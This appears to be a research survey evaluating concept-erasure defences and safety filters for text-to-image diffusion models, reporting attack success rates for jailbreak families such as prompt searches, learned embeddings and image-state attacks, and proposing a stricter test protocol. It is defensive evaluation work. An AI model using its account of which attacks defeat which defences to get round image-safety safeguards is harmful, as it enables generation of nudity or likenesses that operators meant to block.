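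$$\epsilon^* = \frac{z_t - \alpha_t z^{\text{ref}}}{\sigma_t} = \epsilon + \frac{\alpha_t}{\sigma_t}\,(z^{\text{src}} - z^{\text{ref}})$$

As the right-hand side shows, the model is trained to remove the difference between the two pictures as if it were extra noise. Suppose one number in the latent is 1.0 in the original and 0.2 in the edited copy, with $\alpha_t = 0.8$, $\sigma_t = 0.6$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$. Then $z_t$ is 1.1 and the target is about 1.57 instead of 0.5. Removing that much noise gives $(1.1 - 0.6 \times 1.57)/0.8$, or about 0.2, which is the copy's value.

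For styles and celebrities, training minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \epsilon^* \rVert^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing) - \epsilon^* \rVert^2 + \lVert \epsilon_\theta(z'_t, c_r) - \epsilon_0(z'_t, c_r) \rVert^2$$

The first term trains the model with the picture's prompt $c$, and the second with an empty prompt. The third keeps the model's predictions for the edited copies close to those of the original model, $\epsilon_0$. Here $z'_t$ is the edited copy with noise added, and $c_r$ is either prompt.

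The second term matters most for attacks that use no text, because most erasure methods leave the prediction for an empty prompt almost unchanged. Xiang and colleagues measured each term's effect on Van Gogh's style with their text-free attack TINA+ and with FID. Lower scores are better on both.

| Terms used in training | TINA+ success (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|
| With the prompt | 66.0 | 16.0 |
| Without the prompt | 2.0 | 25.3 |
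| Both | 0.0 | 22.0 |
| Both, plus preservation | 0.0 | 14.7 |

Training with the prompt alone leaves the model about as exposed to TINA+ as ESD or AdvUnlearn does. This is good experimental evidence that text-free attacks succeed because developers train only the model's response to text.

The defence's success also depends on which layers are changed. When the team used all three terms but changed only the key and value matrices of the cross-attention layers, which UCE and RECE also edit, TINA+ still succeeded in 46 per cent of attempts. Changing only the self-attention layers stopped TINA+ but let UnlearnDiffAtk, a prompt search, recover the style in three of fifty cases. Changing both kinds of attention layer stopped both attacks.

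### How far to trust the seven-attack result

The highest success rate of the seven attacks against VisualErase was 0 per cent for Van Gogh's style, 8 per cent for Taylor Swift and 0.1 per cent for nudity. The 8 per cent may be too high. Three prompt searches had non-zero rates for Swift. Xiang and colleagues looked at all eight pictures that the face classifier had counted as successes for those searches, and none looked like her. They don't report the same check for TINA+, which succeeded in 6 per cent of attempts.

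The figure for nudity depends much more on which evaluator is used. The team's own evaluator counts a blurred body as safe, and VisualErase sometimes produces one. The team set the evaluator's thresholds on 83 labelled pictures, where it raised no false alarms but missed four of the nineteen explicit ones. NudeNet, the usual detector, gives very different success rates (in per cent) for the same attacks.

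| Attack | No defence | AdvUnlearn | STEREO | VisualErase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P4D | 100.0 | 18.3 | 24.7 | 26.3 |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 100.0 | 23.2 | 25.4 | 30.5 |
| CCE | 32.4 | 76.8 | 16.9 | 0.0 |
| TINA+ | 100.0 | 92.4 | 97.5 | 19.5 |

NudeNet raises false alarms, and the examples that Xiang and colleagues print include armour and puppets. The true rates are probably well below NudeNet's, but the other evaluator missed a fifth of the explicit pictures in its own calibration set, so its results can't support a claim as precise as a maximum of 0.1 per cent. VisualErase has an advantage under CCE and TINA+ with either evaluator, but under prompt searches it loses that advantage when NudeNet is used, scoring slightly worse than both AdvUnlearn and STEREO.

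TINA+ is also not an unseen attack here. The same lead researchers had already created it, they cite it as the reason for designing VisualErase, and they compared training settings by how well each one resisted it. UnlearnDiffAtk also influenced the choice of layers. CCE is a better test of generalisation because VisualErase's training involves no search for embeddings and the published comparisons of settings don't include CCE. The attack failed completely against all three erased concepts. The team knew about CCE, but this result is still stronger evidence than STEREO's low rate, because STEREO trains on the kind of embeddings CCE learns.

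Xiang and colleagues do not report testing VisualErase against adaptive attacks, fluent rewording or further training of the weights. Testing against further training is important because the method is meant to protect released models, and several other erasures that looked complete weakened after harmless fine-tuning. The published results for VisualErase appear to come only from its developers, who plan to release the picture pairs and the code for making them so that others could repeat the work.

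### Erasing a concept from the activations

Moon, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Subspaces in Diffusion Models*, present CASE, a method that needs less computation. Like UCE, it calculates new key and value matrices directly, but it works from the cross-attention layers' outputs, or activations, instead of text embeddings. Text embeddings stay the same throughout generation, whereas activations also depend on the half-finished picture, the denoising step and the layer.

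Moon and colleagues first tested whether activations represent a concept better than text embeddings do. They took six short prompts that named a concept, such as "a photo of Pikachu", and trained one simple classifier on the six text embeddings and another on the six activation vectors. When tested on more varied prompts for the same concept, the text classifier recognised 12.0 per cent of them and the activation classifier 64.3 per cent. An edit based on activations should therefore cover more wordings than the developer lists.

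To build the edit, the program generates pictures from prompts for the unwanted concept and from prompts for related concepts that the model should keep. It finds the main directions in which each set of activations varies. If $P_F$ projects onto the directions to forget and $P_R$ onto those to retain, the program multiplies the old key and value matrices by

$$E = I - P_F(I - P_R)$$

The edit does not change an activation that lies entirely within the retained directions. If the forget direction is $(1, 0)$ and the retained direction is $(0.6, 0.8)$, the edit turns $(1, 0)$ into $(0.36, 0)$, so 36 per cent of the unwanted signal remains because it overlaps with a direction the model has to keep. For nudity, Moon and colleagues found no suitable set of related concepts, so they set $P_R$ to zero and removed the forget directions completely.

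They tested the nudity edit with two prompt searches, CCE, and the noise probe from Lu and colleagues. The table shows how often NudeNet found nudity, in per cent.

| Attack | ESD | MACE | SAFREE | UCE | CASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 95.8 | 83.1 | 83.1 | 99.2 | 34.7 |
| MMA | 62.0 | 8.0 | 86.0 | 94.0 | 4.0 |
| CCE | 64.1 | 78.9 | 22.5 | 51.4 | 23.2 |
| Noise probe | 43.3 | 3.3 | 23.3 | 43.3 | 3.3 |

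CASE avoids the lopsided results of the other methods, and its developers built it without using any attack. But its protection is only moderate, since UnlearnDiffAtk succeeds about a third of the time and CCE nearly a quarter. The comparison also leaves out STEREO and AdvUnlearn, which would have been harder to beat at resisting prompt searches.

The noise probe is weak evidence about the image state. Its rates are all close to multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests that Moon and colleagues ran only about thirty cases. HiRM also did well on the same kind of probe, even though it doesn't change the denoising network. CASE edits only the key and value matrices, and VisualErase remained vulnerable to TINA+ when Xiang and colleagues restricted its edits to those matrices. CASE may well have the same weakness, but Moon and colleagues did not test it with TINA+ or an adaptive attack. They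 acknowledge that its suppression isn't absolute.

*BARRIER* focuses on protecting the pictures that should stay the same. It finds the range of activations that the unwanted concept produces, lets training change a layer's response within that range, and penalises changes outside it. The penalty uses interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. If a weight changes by 0.1 and a protected activation can lie between 2 and 3, the layer's response changes by between 0.2 and 0.3. The penalty is the sum of the squares of those limits, $0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13$, which is at least as large as the squared change at any point in the range.

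This gives a mathematical guarantee of preservation, but not of erasure. Against BARRIER, Ring-A-Bell recovered nudity in 16.84 per cent of attempts, more often than CCE but less often than UnlearnDiffAtk. BARRIER therefore gives some protection against two families without adversarial training, but in the same test STEREO did better against all three attacks and had a better FID. Like CASE, BARRIER can't be ranked reliably across papers. UnlearnDiffAtk had similar success rates against CASE (34.7 per cent) and BARRIER (37.89 per cent). However, its success rate against ESD was 95.8 per cent in the CASE paper and 43.15 per cent in the BARRIER paper, so the CASE paper's test was probably harder.

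New erasure methods are often tested against two attack families. *GRACE* (2026), for example, uses Ring-A-Bell and an attack that searches for embeddings to test the erasure of nudity, faces, characters and artistic styles. Such a pair can expose a defence that works only on prompts, but it doesn't test whether the defence withstands attacks on the image state.

### When do several layers help?

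An operator can also combine defences. Suppose that a prompt filter misses 100 of 1,000 harmful requests, and an image filter misses 200 of the pictures that those 1,000 requests would produce. If the image filter does as well on the prompt filter's misses as on everything else, it lets through a fifth of them, and 20 harmful pictures reach users. If it happens to miss all 100, the second filter adds nothing. The combined miss rate is

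$$m_1 \times m_{2|1}$$

where $m_1$ is the first filter's miss rate and $m_{2|1}$ is the second filter's miss rate on what the first one missed. Developers usually publish the second filter's rate over all requests, and multiplying that by $m_1$ gives the right answer only if the two filters' errors are independent.

Zhang and colleagues tested two prompt filters and two image filters on T2I-RiskyPrompt, and their results include both kinds of case. The last column of the table shows the percentage of prompts that would still produce a harmful image if the four filters' errors were independent, calculated from the published rates for each filter alone.

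| Category | No filter | Keyword list alone | Text classifier alone | All four | All four, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other illegal activities | 64.1 | 27.9 | 27.9 | 11.3 | 8.6 |
| Political figures | 91.4 | 17.8 | 30.7 | 17.7 | 4.9 |
| Average of all fourteen | 79.0 | 11.9 | 24.7 | 8.9 | 2.3 |

For the mixed category of other illegal activities, the filters' combined miss rate is close to the product of their individual miss rates, as it would be if their errors were independent. For political figures, the other three filters caught almost nothing that the keyword list had missed. A prompt that describes a politician without using a listed name probably gives the text classifier little evidence either, and neither image filter specialises in recognising politicians. Overall, about four times as many prompts got through as would have if the filters' errors were independent.

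These averages are approximate. Zhang and colleagues report an average of 17.0 per cent for the text classifier, but its fourteen category figures average 24.7 per cent. There is also a mistake somewhere in the weapons results, which show the four filters together letting through more (18.1 per cent) than the text classifier alone (11.0 per cent).

Even if two filters fail independently on one set of requests, their failures overlap more under attack, because an attacker who can keep trying will look for requests that both miss. Filters that examine different things, such as the wording and the finished picture, should share fewer failures than two prompt filters, but an operator still has to test the whole system against people who know how it works.

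### Repairing the picture during generation

GuardPaint, the method from Dhoot and colleagues that repaints unsafe regions in the last denoising steps, adds a layer inside the generation process. For each of its five candidate repairs, it calculates

$$u = \max(S - S_0 - 0.01,\ 0) \times [P \ge \tau_P] \times [F \ge \tau_F] \times B$$

where $S_0$ and $S$ are the safety scores before and after the repair, $P$ measures the picture's quality and $F$ its fidelity to the prompt. Each square bracket is 1 if the score reaches its threshold and 0 otherwise, and $B$ is a further score between 0 and 1. GuardPaint uses the repair with the highest $u$, or keeps the original picture if every candidate scores zero.

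GuardPaint uses one network, the auditor, to detect whether a picture needs repair, locate the region and assess the candidate repairs, so errors at these stages are likely to coincide. If the auditor misses nudity, no repair begins. It detected 78 per cent of the nude test images and 89 per cent of the violent ones.

GuardPaint's reported gains shrink on newer models. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, SneakyPrompt's success rate fell by about three quarters, from 7.00 to 1.79 per cent. MMA's rate on SDXL fell by a quarter, from 5.25 to 3.92 per cent, and SneakyPrompt's rate on FLUX.1 fell by only 15 per cent. These reductions are uncertain because the starting rates come from another benchmark that already included two filters. The gains may shrink because GuardPaint always paints its repairs with a network based on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Dhoot and colleagues also found that newer models sometimes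 partly overrode an early repair and left a blurred region.

All five attacks in the GuardPaint tests enter through the prompt. A check on the picture itself could in principle also stop attacks that use a learned embedding or a supplied image, but Dhoot and colleagues didn't test this. They also report no adaptive attack on the auditor.

### What stronger protection does to other pictures

A defence can always stop more attacks by damaging the model, so success rates mean little without a measure of utility. Zhang and colleagues took nine defences that work inside the generator and tested them on plainly worded risky prompts, without attacks. The table shows the percentage of prompts that still produced a harmful image for six of the defences and two of the harm categories. It also gives two measures of utility, FID and CLIP similarity. A higher CLIP similarity is better.

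| Defence | Pornography | Violence | FID | CLIP similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6 | 74.2 | – | 30.97 |
| SLD | 87.4 | 17.9 | 14.90 | 29.99 |
| UCE | 61.8 | 37.5 | 16.60 | 29.65 |
| RECE | 39.9 | 20.0 | 23.05 | 28.35 |
| SafetyDPO | 46.0 | 18.1 | 15.82 | 30.00 |
| MACE | 19.0 | 1.1 | 36.52 | 25.08 |
| TRCE | 3.2 | 11.4 | 12.11 | 30.48 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that protection trades off significantly against image quality, citing MACE as their example. UCE and RECE make a cleaner comparison, because RECE is UCE with extra rounds of erasure. Those rounds cut the pornography figure from 61.8 to 39.9 per cent but raised FID from 16.60 to 23.05.

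TRCE, a fine-tuning method that erases a concept from both the text and visual sides of the model, doesn't fit this pattern. It did better than MACE on pornography and did the least damage of any method in the table. MACE was stronger on the other three categories in the same group, most clearly on illegal activities, where 15.3 per cent of prompts still worked with MACE and 40.1 per cent with TRCE. So an operator may have to give up some quality to suppress many kinds of content at once, but how much depends heavily on the method. These tests involved no attacks, so they don't show whether TRCE would hold across attack families.

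VisualErase also seems to escape the pattern at first. Its FID was 14.7 after erasing Van Gogh's style, compared with 14.0 for the undefended model and 15.8 for STEREO. For Taylor Swift it was 13.8, slightly better than the undefended model, and for nudity 15.5. (These figures aren't comparable with the FID figures in the T2I-RiskyPrompt table, which come from a different test.) The preservation term explains much of this, since it lowered FID from 22.0 to 14.7 without making TINA+ effective again. In the AdvUnlearn experiments, by contrast, adding a preservation term to adversarial training of the denoising network removed much of the protection that the training had provided.

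Erasing nudity took more work than erasing Van Gogh. Changing all the attention layers, which had been enough for Van Gogh, still let TINA+ succeed 6.8 per cent of the time. Changing nearly everything outside the cross-attention layers cut this to 0.8 per cent but raised FID to 16.7. Xiang and colleagues lowered both figures by changing only the 10 per cent of those weights that most affected the erasure. The nudity runs all took 5,000 training steps, compared with 1,000 for Van Gogh.

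A model can have a good FID and still be seriously damaged, because FID compares large collections of everyday pictures. Moon and colleagues also measured whether a model could still draw nine related concepts. The table gives their results for erasing a cartoon or film character, averaged over Mickey Mouse, Pikachu and Buzz Lightyear. All figures except FID are percentages. The AdaVD method adjusts the cross-attention values during generation.

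| Defence | Erased character appears | Appears under Ring-A-Bell | Other characters still appear | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.5 | 42.5 | 66.3 | 13.20 |
| Receler | 0.6 | 1.0 | 15.2 | 13.92 |
| ESD | 1.4 | 0.9 | 31.0 | 13.96 |
| UCE | 1.1 | 1.1 | 48.2 | 14.06 |
| CASE | 7.7 | 11.4 | 59.8 | 13.58 |
| AdaVD | 3.7 | 34.1 | 66.7 | 14.35 |

Receler did almost no harm to FID, but it removed more than three quarters of the model's ability to draw other characters. The methods that best resisted Ring-A-Bell also lost the most related characters, a trade-off that FID does not show. CASE kept most of them but failed to block the erased character more often. For nudity, where CASE had no concepts to retain, its score for preserving nearby concepts fell from 0.609 to 0.402, although its FID was still only 14.32.

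Xiang and colleagues publish no comparable scores for VisualErase. They measured utility on everyday photo captions, so their results don't show whether a model can still imitate Monet after Van Gogh's style is erased, or still draw other singers correctly after Taylor Swift is erased. The preservation term covers only the edited copies, which for Van Gogh are realistic pictures, not other artists' paintings. Related concepts remain untested, so VisualErase has been shown to avoid the trade-off only for ordinary pictures.

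BARRIER shows that a guarantee about preservation doesn't prevent visible change. After nudity erasure, FID rose from 14.10 to 16.61 on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and from 21.32 to 31.11 on FLUX.1. The guarantee limits how much the responses of selected layers can change, but it doesn't directly limit changes to the finished pictures. On FLUX.1, CLIP similarity hardly changed, so the pictures still matched their prompts even though their general appearance had shifted.

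Erasing more concepts also weakens the match between other pictures and their prompts. When Moon and colleagues used CASE to erase one artistic style, pictures in other styles had a CLIP similarity of 25.11 to their prompts. When they erased a hundred styles together, the similarity was 19.59. With UCE it fell further, from 25.40 to 17.27.

### Time and computing power

The amount of computing needed isn't the main obstacle for most of these designs. VisualErase took 14.2 minutes to erase Van Gogh's style on one H100, a high-end data-centre processor, compared with 30.0 minutes for STEREO. These figures exclude data preparation, which took another 11.8 minutes for STEREO. Xiang and colleagues don't report how long it took to make VisualErase's 1,000 pairs, which may be the larger part of the work.

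CASE needs no training. With its standard settings for a style or a character, it generates 600 short sequences of ten denoising steps each, about as much denoising as 120 ordinary pictures take. The edited model runs as fast as the original. According to *GRACE*, methods that avoid training generally erase less reliably or preserve less of what should remain, though CASE's results on related characters suggest this isn't always true.

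GuardPaint adds only a quick check at each audited step for pictures it doesn't flag, but repairing a flagged picture adds seven or eight seconds per step on the older models and about twenty on FLUX.1. In a trial with ten adversarial prompts, the average time per prompt ranged from 28 seconds on Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 145 seconds on FLUX.1, depending partly on how many corrections the system allowed. An operator could accept that delay for the few requests that trigger a repair, but false alarms would delay ordinary users too.

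## What would a claim of robustness have to show?

Dhoot and colleagues write that GuardPaint works against "five jailbreak families", but the five attacks they test cover only two (fluent wording and strings found by search) of the families that matter for generalisation. Most claims of robustness rest on a similarly short list of attacks.

The table shows which families the developers of ten defences from 2025 and 2026 covered in their main robustness tests. Two of the ten have not appeared earlier in this report. *Forget Many, Forget Right* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents ScaPre, which calculates new cross-attention weights that erase many concepts at once. *Unlearn in Context* (Pham, Truong and colleagues, 2026) presents Diversified Unlearning, an add-on that trains existing erasure methods on pairs of phrases that share a context and differ only in the concept to erase.

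| Defence | Fluent wording | Searched strings | Learned embeddings | Image state | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualErase | – | yes | yes | yes | – |
| CASE | – | yes | yes | yes | – |
| Diversified Unlearning | yes | yes | – | yes | – |
| HiRM | – | yes | – | yes | – |
| BARRIER | – | yes | yes | – | – |
| Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring | – | yes | yes | – | – |
| GuardPaint | yes | yes | – | – | – |
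| ScaPre | – | yes | – | – | – |
| AEGIS | – | yes | – | – | – |
| SPEED | – | yes | – | – | – |

All ten teams tested against prompt strings found by search, four against learned embeddings, four against attacks on the image state, and two against fluently worded prompts. None of these main tests included further training of the weights. The ten aren't a random sample, and ResAlign's developers did test further training, but they had designed their method to withstand it. *CE-SDWV* (Tu, Feng and colleagues, 2025), whose defence removes a concept from the text embedding, also used two prompt searches, UnlearnDiffAtk and Ring-A-Bell.

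A "yes" in the table may not mean much. Pham and colleagues tested three families of attack, but each on a different concept: Ring-A-Bell on nudity, indirect wording on the character Mario, and a noise-based attack on ten celebrities. The last result is encouraging, because adding their method to an existing one called AP cut the celebrities' average likeness score under the noise attack from 39.63 to 14.94 out of 100. But no model faced all three attacks, so nobody can say which would work best against any one model. Moon and colleagues ran their full set of attacks on CASE only for nudity, and used Ring-A-Bell alone for styles, characters and celebrities.

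### A benchmark that covers one family

Standard benchmarks could correct this, but one of the newest has the same gap. Mansi and colleagues released eval-unlearn in 2026 because developers were testing their methods on different data and settings, which made results hard to compare. The library runs twelve defences through the same process, keeps software versions fixed as of September 2026 and saves the full settings with each score.

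It has nine metrics. One measures how often the I2P prompts still produce the erased content, three measure image quality and fidelity to the prompt, and two measure how well the model keeps other concepts. The other three measure robustness to the attacks Ring-A-Bell, MMA and P4D. All three attacks search for a prompt, so a ranking based on them can't show whether a defence fails against attacks through learned embeddings, the image state or further training.

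Mansi and colleagues publish their nudity scores on a public leaderboard, not in the paper. Xiang and colleagues' experiments on VisualErase give some idea of what such a ranking would not show. They ran the same three attacks on ESD and AdvUnlearn, two of the twelve defences in the library. The table shows how often NudeNet found nudity, in per cent.

| Attack | In eval-unlearn | ESD | AdvUnlearn |
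|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell | yes | 50.5 | 2.1 |
| MMA | yes | 13.1 | 1.7 |
| P4D | yes | 69.0 | 18.3 |
| CCE | no | 74.7 | 76.8 |
| TINA+ | no | 86.4 | 92.4 |

The three attacks in the library have an average success rate of 44.2 per cent against ESD and 7.4 per cent against AdvUnlearn. AdvUnlearn does slightly worse than ESD against the other two attacks. A developer choosing a model to release openly would conclude from the first three rows that AdvUnlearn is a much better defence, without learning that the other two attacks usually defeat it.

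The gap would be fairly easy to close, because anyone can add a metric to eval-unlearn without changing its core code. Mansi and colleagues plan to add newer versions of Stable Diffusion, measures of time and memory, and more concepts, but they don't mention other attack families.

### The average and the worst case

Even when a test includes several families of attack, the conclusion depends on how the developers summarise the results. The seven-attack comparison of AdvUnlearn and ESD on Van Gogh's style can be summarised in four ways, each as a percentage.

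| Summary of attack success | AdvUnlearn | ESD |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the five prompt searches | 0.4 | 14.0 |
| Mean of all seven attacks | 16.3 | 19.7 |
| Mean of the three families, weighted equally | 37.5 | 27.3 |
| Most successful attack | 68.0 | 60.0 |

AdvUnlearn does better on the first two and ESD on the last two. The mean of all seven attacks depends on which ones the testers include. Adding a sixth prompt search that never succeeded would lower AdvUnlearn's mean from 16.3 to 14.3 per cent without making the model any safer. Weighting the families equally avoids that problem.

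The worst-case difference of eight points is too small to rank the two defences. Xiang and colleagues give fifty cases for UnlearnDiffAtk on this style, and the published rates for TINA+ are also what fifty cases would produce. On that assumption, TINA+ succeeded 34 times against AdvUnlearn and 30 times against ESD. The standard error of the difference between two rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, each from $n$ separate cases, is

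$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

which here is 9.6 percentage points. The 95 per cent confidence interval therefore runs from ESD being about 27 points better to AdvUnlearn being about 11 points better. If both models faced the same fifty cases, a paired comparison is more sensitive. The evidence against AdvUnlearn would be strongest if the attack beat it in all 30 cases where it beat ESD, and in four more. Even then, chance alone would produce a split of four to nil in one direction or the other one time in eight.

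CCE's success rates are much further apart, at 44 per cent against AdvUnlearn and 8 per cent against ESD. If each rate comes from fifty cases, the gap is more than four standard errors. The evidence therefore supports the claim that the two defences have different weaknesses, but not the claim that ESD has the better worst case. A test using separate samples would need about 560 cases per model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of eight points.

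Taking the worst case also tends to overstate the success rate, because the highest of several noisy figures is often high partly by chance. If seven attacks each have a true success rate of 10 per cent and each is tested on fifty cases, the highest observed rate will average about 16 per cent. A developer can correct for this by running the most successful attack again on new cases and reporting the second result.

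Robustness is even harder to judge from a score that combines it with other qualities. Moon and colleagues rank defences by the harmonic mean of suppression, retention, resistance to the Ring-A-Bell attack and image quality. For artistic styles, CASE comes first with 0.655, followed by ESD with 0.599 and Receler with 0.525. Yet Ring-A-Bell recovered the style in 17.4 per cent of attempts against CASE, 6.2 per cent against ESD and 2.5 per cent against Receler. The combined score suits someone who values all four qualities equally, but an operator worried mainly about Ring-A-Bell would rank the three defences in the reverse order.

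### Errors in the prompts, the detectors and the counts

All these rates are reliable only if the test prompts and the judge are sound. Many studies use I2P, and Jin and colleagues had people relabel all 4,703 of its prompts. The annotators classed 36.3 per cent as safe or irrelevant to image safety. They put another 35.1 per cent under copyright, a category missing from the original labels, and only 122 prompts under sexual content. Annotators rejected even larger shares of other collections, with 371 of 500 prompts rejected from the web forum 4chan and 1,101 of 2,020 supposedly harmful ones from DiffusionDB, a collection of real users' requests.

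These errors directly distort a prompt filter's score. A perfect filter would let the harmless prompts through, so a test that counted every I2P prompt as harmful would score the filter as missing more than a third of the prompts.

The effect on concept erasure is less clear, because the annotators judged the prompts, not the pictures. A harmless-looking prompt is still a fair test of a generator if it makes the undefended model produce nudity. Testers can check this by first running every prompt on the undefended model and reporting how many produce the prohibited content.

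Detectors make two kinds of error. If a detector catches a share $s$ of harmful pictures and wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless ones, a true rate $p$ appears as

$$\text{measured rate} = s\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

In tests by Jin and colleagues, the image filter Q16 caught only 41.0 per cent of harmful pictures and wrongly flagged 6.4 per cent of harmless ones. If Q16 were used to evaluate a defence and had the same error rates, it would flag 23.7 per cent of pictures from a model that produced harmful ones half the time, and 6.4 per cent from a perfectly safe model. The measured improvement would be about 17 percentage points when the real one was 50.

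NudeNet's errors can also make a defence look weaker than it is. In the VisualErase tests, it flagged 36 of 118 cases under UnlearnDiffAtk, but a stricter evaluator built by Xiang and colleagues found no explicit nudity in any of them. However, that evaluator was calibrated on only nineteen explicit pictures, so its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 54 to 94 per cent.

Researchers also count nudity differently. Xiang and colleagues set NudeNet's confidence threshold at 0.45 for their comparison, while Deng and colleagues used 0.6 for ScaPre. In the ScaPre tests, NudeNet detected 743 exposed body parts in images from the undefended Stable Diffusion 1.4, and 381 of these were armpits, bellies or feet. A defence could therefore halve its "nudity" count without removing anything that most operators would prohibit.

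Object classifiers have similar problems. Xiang and colleagues erased the tench, a freshwater fish, and found that the classifier often labelled fishing scenes, blurred objects and ordinary fish as tench, so they published only example pictures for that concept. Deng and colleagues tested ESD on Imagenette, a standard set of ten object classes that includes the tench, and report that it still produced the fish 64.7 per cent of the time, though some of those images may show other fish.

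The number of pictures per attempt matters as well. If each picture has a probability $p$ of showing the concept, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $k$ pictures shows it is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

At $p = 5$ per cent, this gives 9.8 per cent for two pictures and 71 per cent for 24. The T2I-RiskyPrompt tests counted the worse of two pictures, and Lu and colleagues' noise probe kept the best match from 24. Real users can generate many pictures too, so both choices are reasonable, but a reader needs both $k$ and the rate for a single picture.

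A related rule affects the nudity results for VisualErase. For P4D, UnlearnDiffAtk and TINA+, Xiang and colleagues count a case as a success if either the attack or the ordinary request produces nudity. The ordinary request alone produced nudity in 35.6 per cent of cases on the undefended model, so it probably accounts for most of the 40 to 42 per cent reported for these attacks. They don't apply the rule to CCE, which may partly explain why its undefended rate is only 3.5 per cent.

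Even the number of cases tested can be unclear. UnlearnDiffAtk's 5.6 per cent success rate against ESD for nudity can't come from the 118 cases used for VisualErase, because six successes would give 5.1 per cent and seven would give 5.9. It would fit eight successes in 142 cases, so the two models in the same column seem to have been tested on different numbers of cases. Publishing the number of successes and attempts behind each percentage would remove the doubt.

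Finally, a table can mix results from different experiments. Deng and colleagues and Pham and colleagues report the same eleven figures for undefended Stable Diffusion 1.4 on I2P and COCO: eight body-part counts, their total, FID and CLIP similarity. Fixed random seeds could explain the match, or one or both papers may have taken the row from earlier work. Separate experiments do not always agree, since other teams counted 646 and 796 exposed body parts for the undefended model. The two papers' figures for defended models differ, with one reporting 315 body parts after ESD and the other 377. If the undefended row comes from one experiment and the defended rows from another, the difference between them reflects the change of set-up as well as the effect of the defence.

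### A test protocol

A tester should first state what access the attacker has, because that determines which attacks are fair. Five of the twelve defences in eval-unlearn work only during generation, and CE-SDWV also leaves the image model's weights unchanged. A claim that any of these is robust can apply only to a service whose operator controls the whole process.

A claim that a closed service is robust needs results for each layer of defence as well as for the whole system. In September 2026, Xiang and colleagues asked a GPT-based image service to replace Taylor Swift's face with an anonymous one. The service blocked the first request after generating an image, and blocked a reworded request before generating one. These refusals show that the service had checks at both stages, but they don't show how often the checks fail or whether the underlying model could still draw Swift. The refusals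 may also count as false alarms, because the researchers were trying to remove a real person's likeness. A provider's safety report would need to give the failure rate of each check and of both together, the number of attempts allowed per user, and the share of harmless requests refused.

The next step is to hold out whole families of attacks from both training and tuning. Tuning is the easiest part to overlook, as the use of TINA+ to compare settings for VisualErase showed. Developers could hold out each family in turn and build a version of the defence without it. Training VisualErase takes 14.2 minutes for an artistic style, so training three versions would take less than 45 minutes, although repeating the tuning would take longer.

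An internal audit can lose its independence in the same way. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Concept Escapes the Audit*, judge erasure mainly by partial diffusion, a test much like Lu and colleagues' completion probe. Their method, AVCE, also uses audit signals during training. This may well make it a better defence, but a good audit score then shows that the training worked, not that the defence generalises.

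Deng and colleagues summarise AVCE's results as a 4.92-fold reduction in attack success compared with the strongest rival. Readers can't tell from such a ratio how safe the model is. It could describe a fall from 50 to about 10 per cent or one from 5 to about 1 per cent, and an operator might accept only the second.

The tester should then run all the families of attacks on the same edited model, with the same concept erased. The report should give the result for each attack, the mean within each family and the worst case, and the rate on the undefended model.

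At least one attack should be adaptive. The ScaPre results suggest how much a fixed set of attack prompts can miss. For Ring-A-Bell and MMA, Deng and colleagues appear to report the share of attacks blocked, which would mean that the two attacks succeeded in 15.5 and 5.4 per cent of attempts. UnlearnDiffAtk, which has access to the edited model, succeeded in 60.9 per cent. An adaptive attack, like the one SafeGuider's developers ran, would also exploit the defence's design. Against GuardPaint, it would most obviously target the auditor.

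Utility has to be measured on the same model, and with the same settings, as the attack results. When Deng and colleagues used UCE and RECE to erase fifty kinds of object at once, a classifier found none of the erased objects in the models' pictures. But the models' CLIP similarity on ordinary captions fell from 31.43 to about 22, and the researchers describe the models' output as having collapsed.

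The measure of utility should also include concepts close to the erased one. Deng and colleagues built a test from groups of similar things, such as breeds of dog, and erased two from each group. After UCE, the classifier recognised the erased concepts in 2.9 per cent of pictures and their neighbours in only 5.6 per cent, down from 86.6 per cent in the original model. After ScaPre, the figures were 5.8 per cent for the erased concepts and 76.3 per cent for their neighbours, so a test of erasure alone would have ranked UCE higher.

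AdvUnlearn has a milder version of the same problem. When Pham and colleagues used it to erase five objects, none of them reappeared, but the model drew other objects recognisably only 45.9 per cent of the time. Adding their paired phrases raised this to 73.2 per cent, but the erased objects then reappeared in 1.2 per cent of pictures.

Last, people should check a sample of the pictures, including some that the detector called safe. In the filter tests by Jin and colleagues, human checks lowered the success rates by at most half a percentage point, or two pictures in 400. They never raised the rate for any of the 35 combinations of model and attack, which suggests that the annotators reviewed only pictures already judged harmful. Such a check can find false alarms but not harmful pictures that the detector missed. If people examine 200 randomly chosen "safe" pictures and find nothing harmful,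 the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 1.5 per cent of all the pictures the detector called safe are harmful.

### What can a finite set of attacks establish?

A sceptic could accept this protocol and still object that passing it proves nothing about the next attack. There are far more possible prompts, embeddings and image states than anyone can test, and attackers choose among them deliberately. Deng and colleagues argue similarly in the AVCE paper that resistance shows only that the tested attacks failed, not that the model has lost the concept.

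The objection is correct, and it also applies to their own audit. They call AVCE's erasure "verifiable", but partial diffusion is another finite test that uses particular starting images, denoising steps and scores. Passing more kinds of test makes a hidden weakness less likely but doesn't rule one out.

Confidence intervals don't answer the objection either, since they cover only further cases of the same kind. If an attack fails in all of $n$ independent cases, the 95 per cent upper limit on its true success rate is

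$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

or roughly $3/n$. Fifty failures out of fifty give a limit of about 6 per cent, and getting the limit down to 1 per cent takes 299 cases. For seven attacks that all fail fifty times, a limit that covers all seven at once is about 9 per cent. None of these numbers says anything about an eighth attack.

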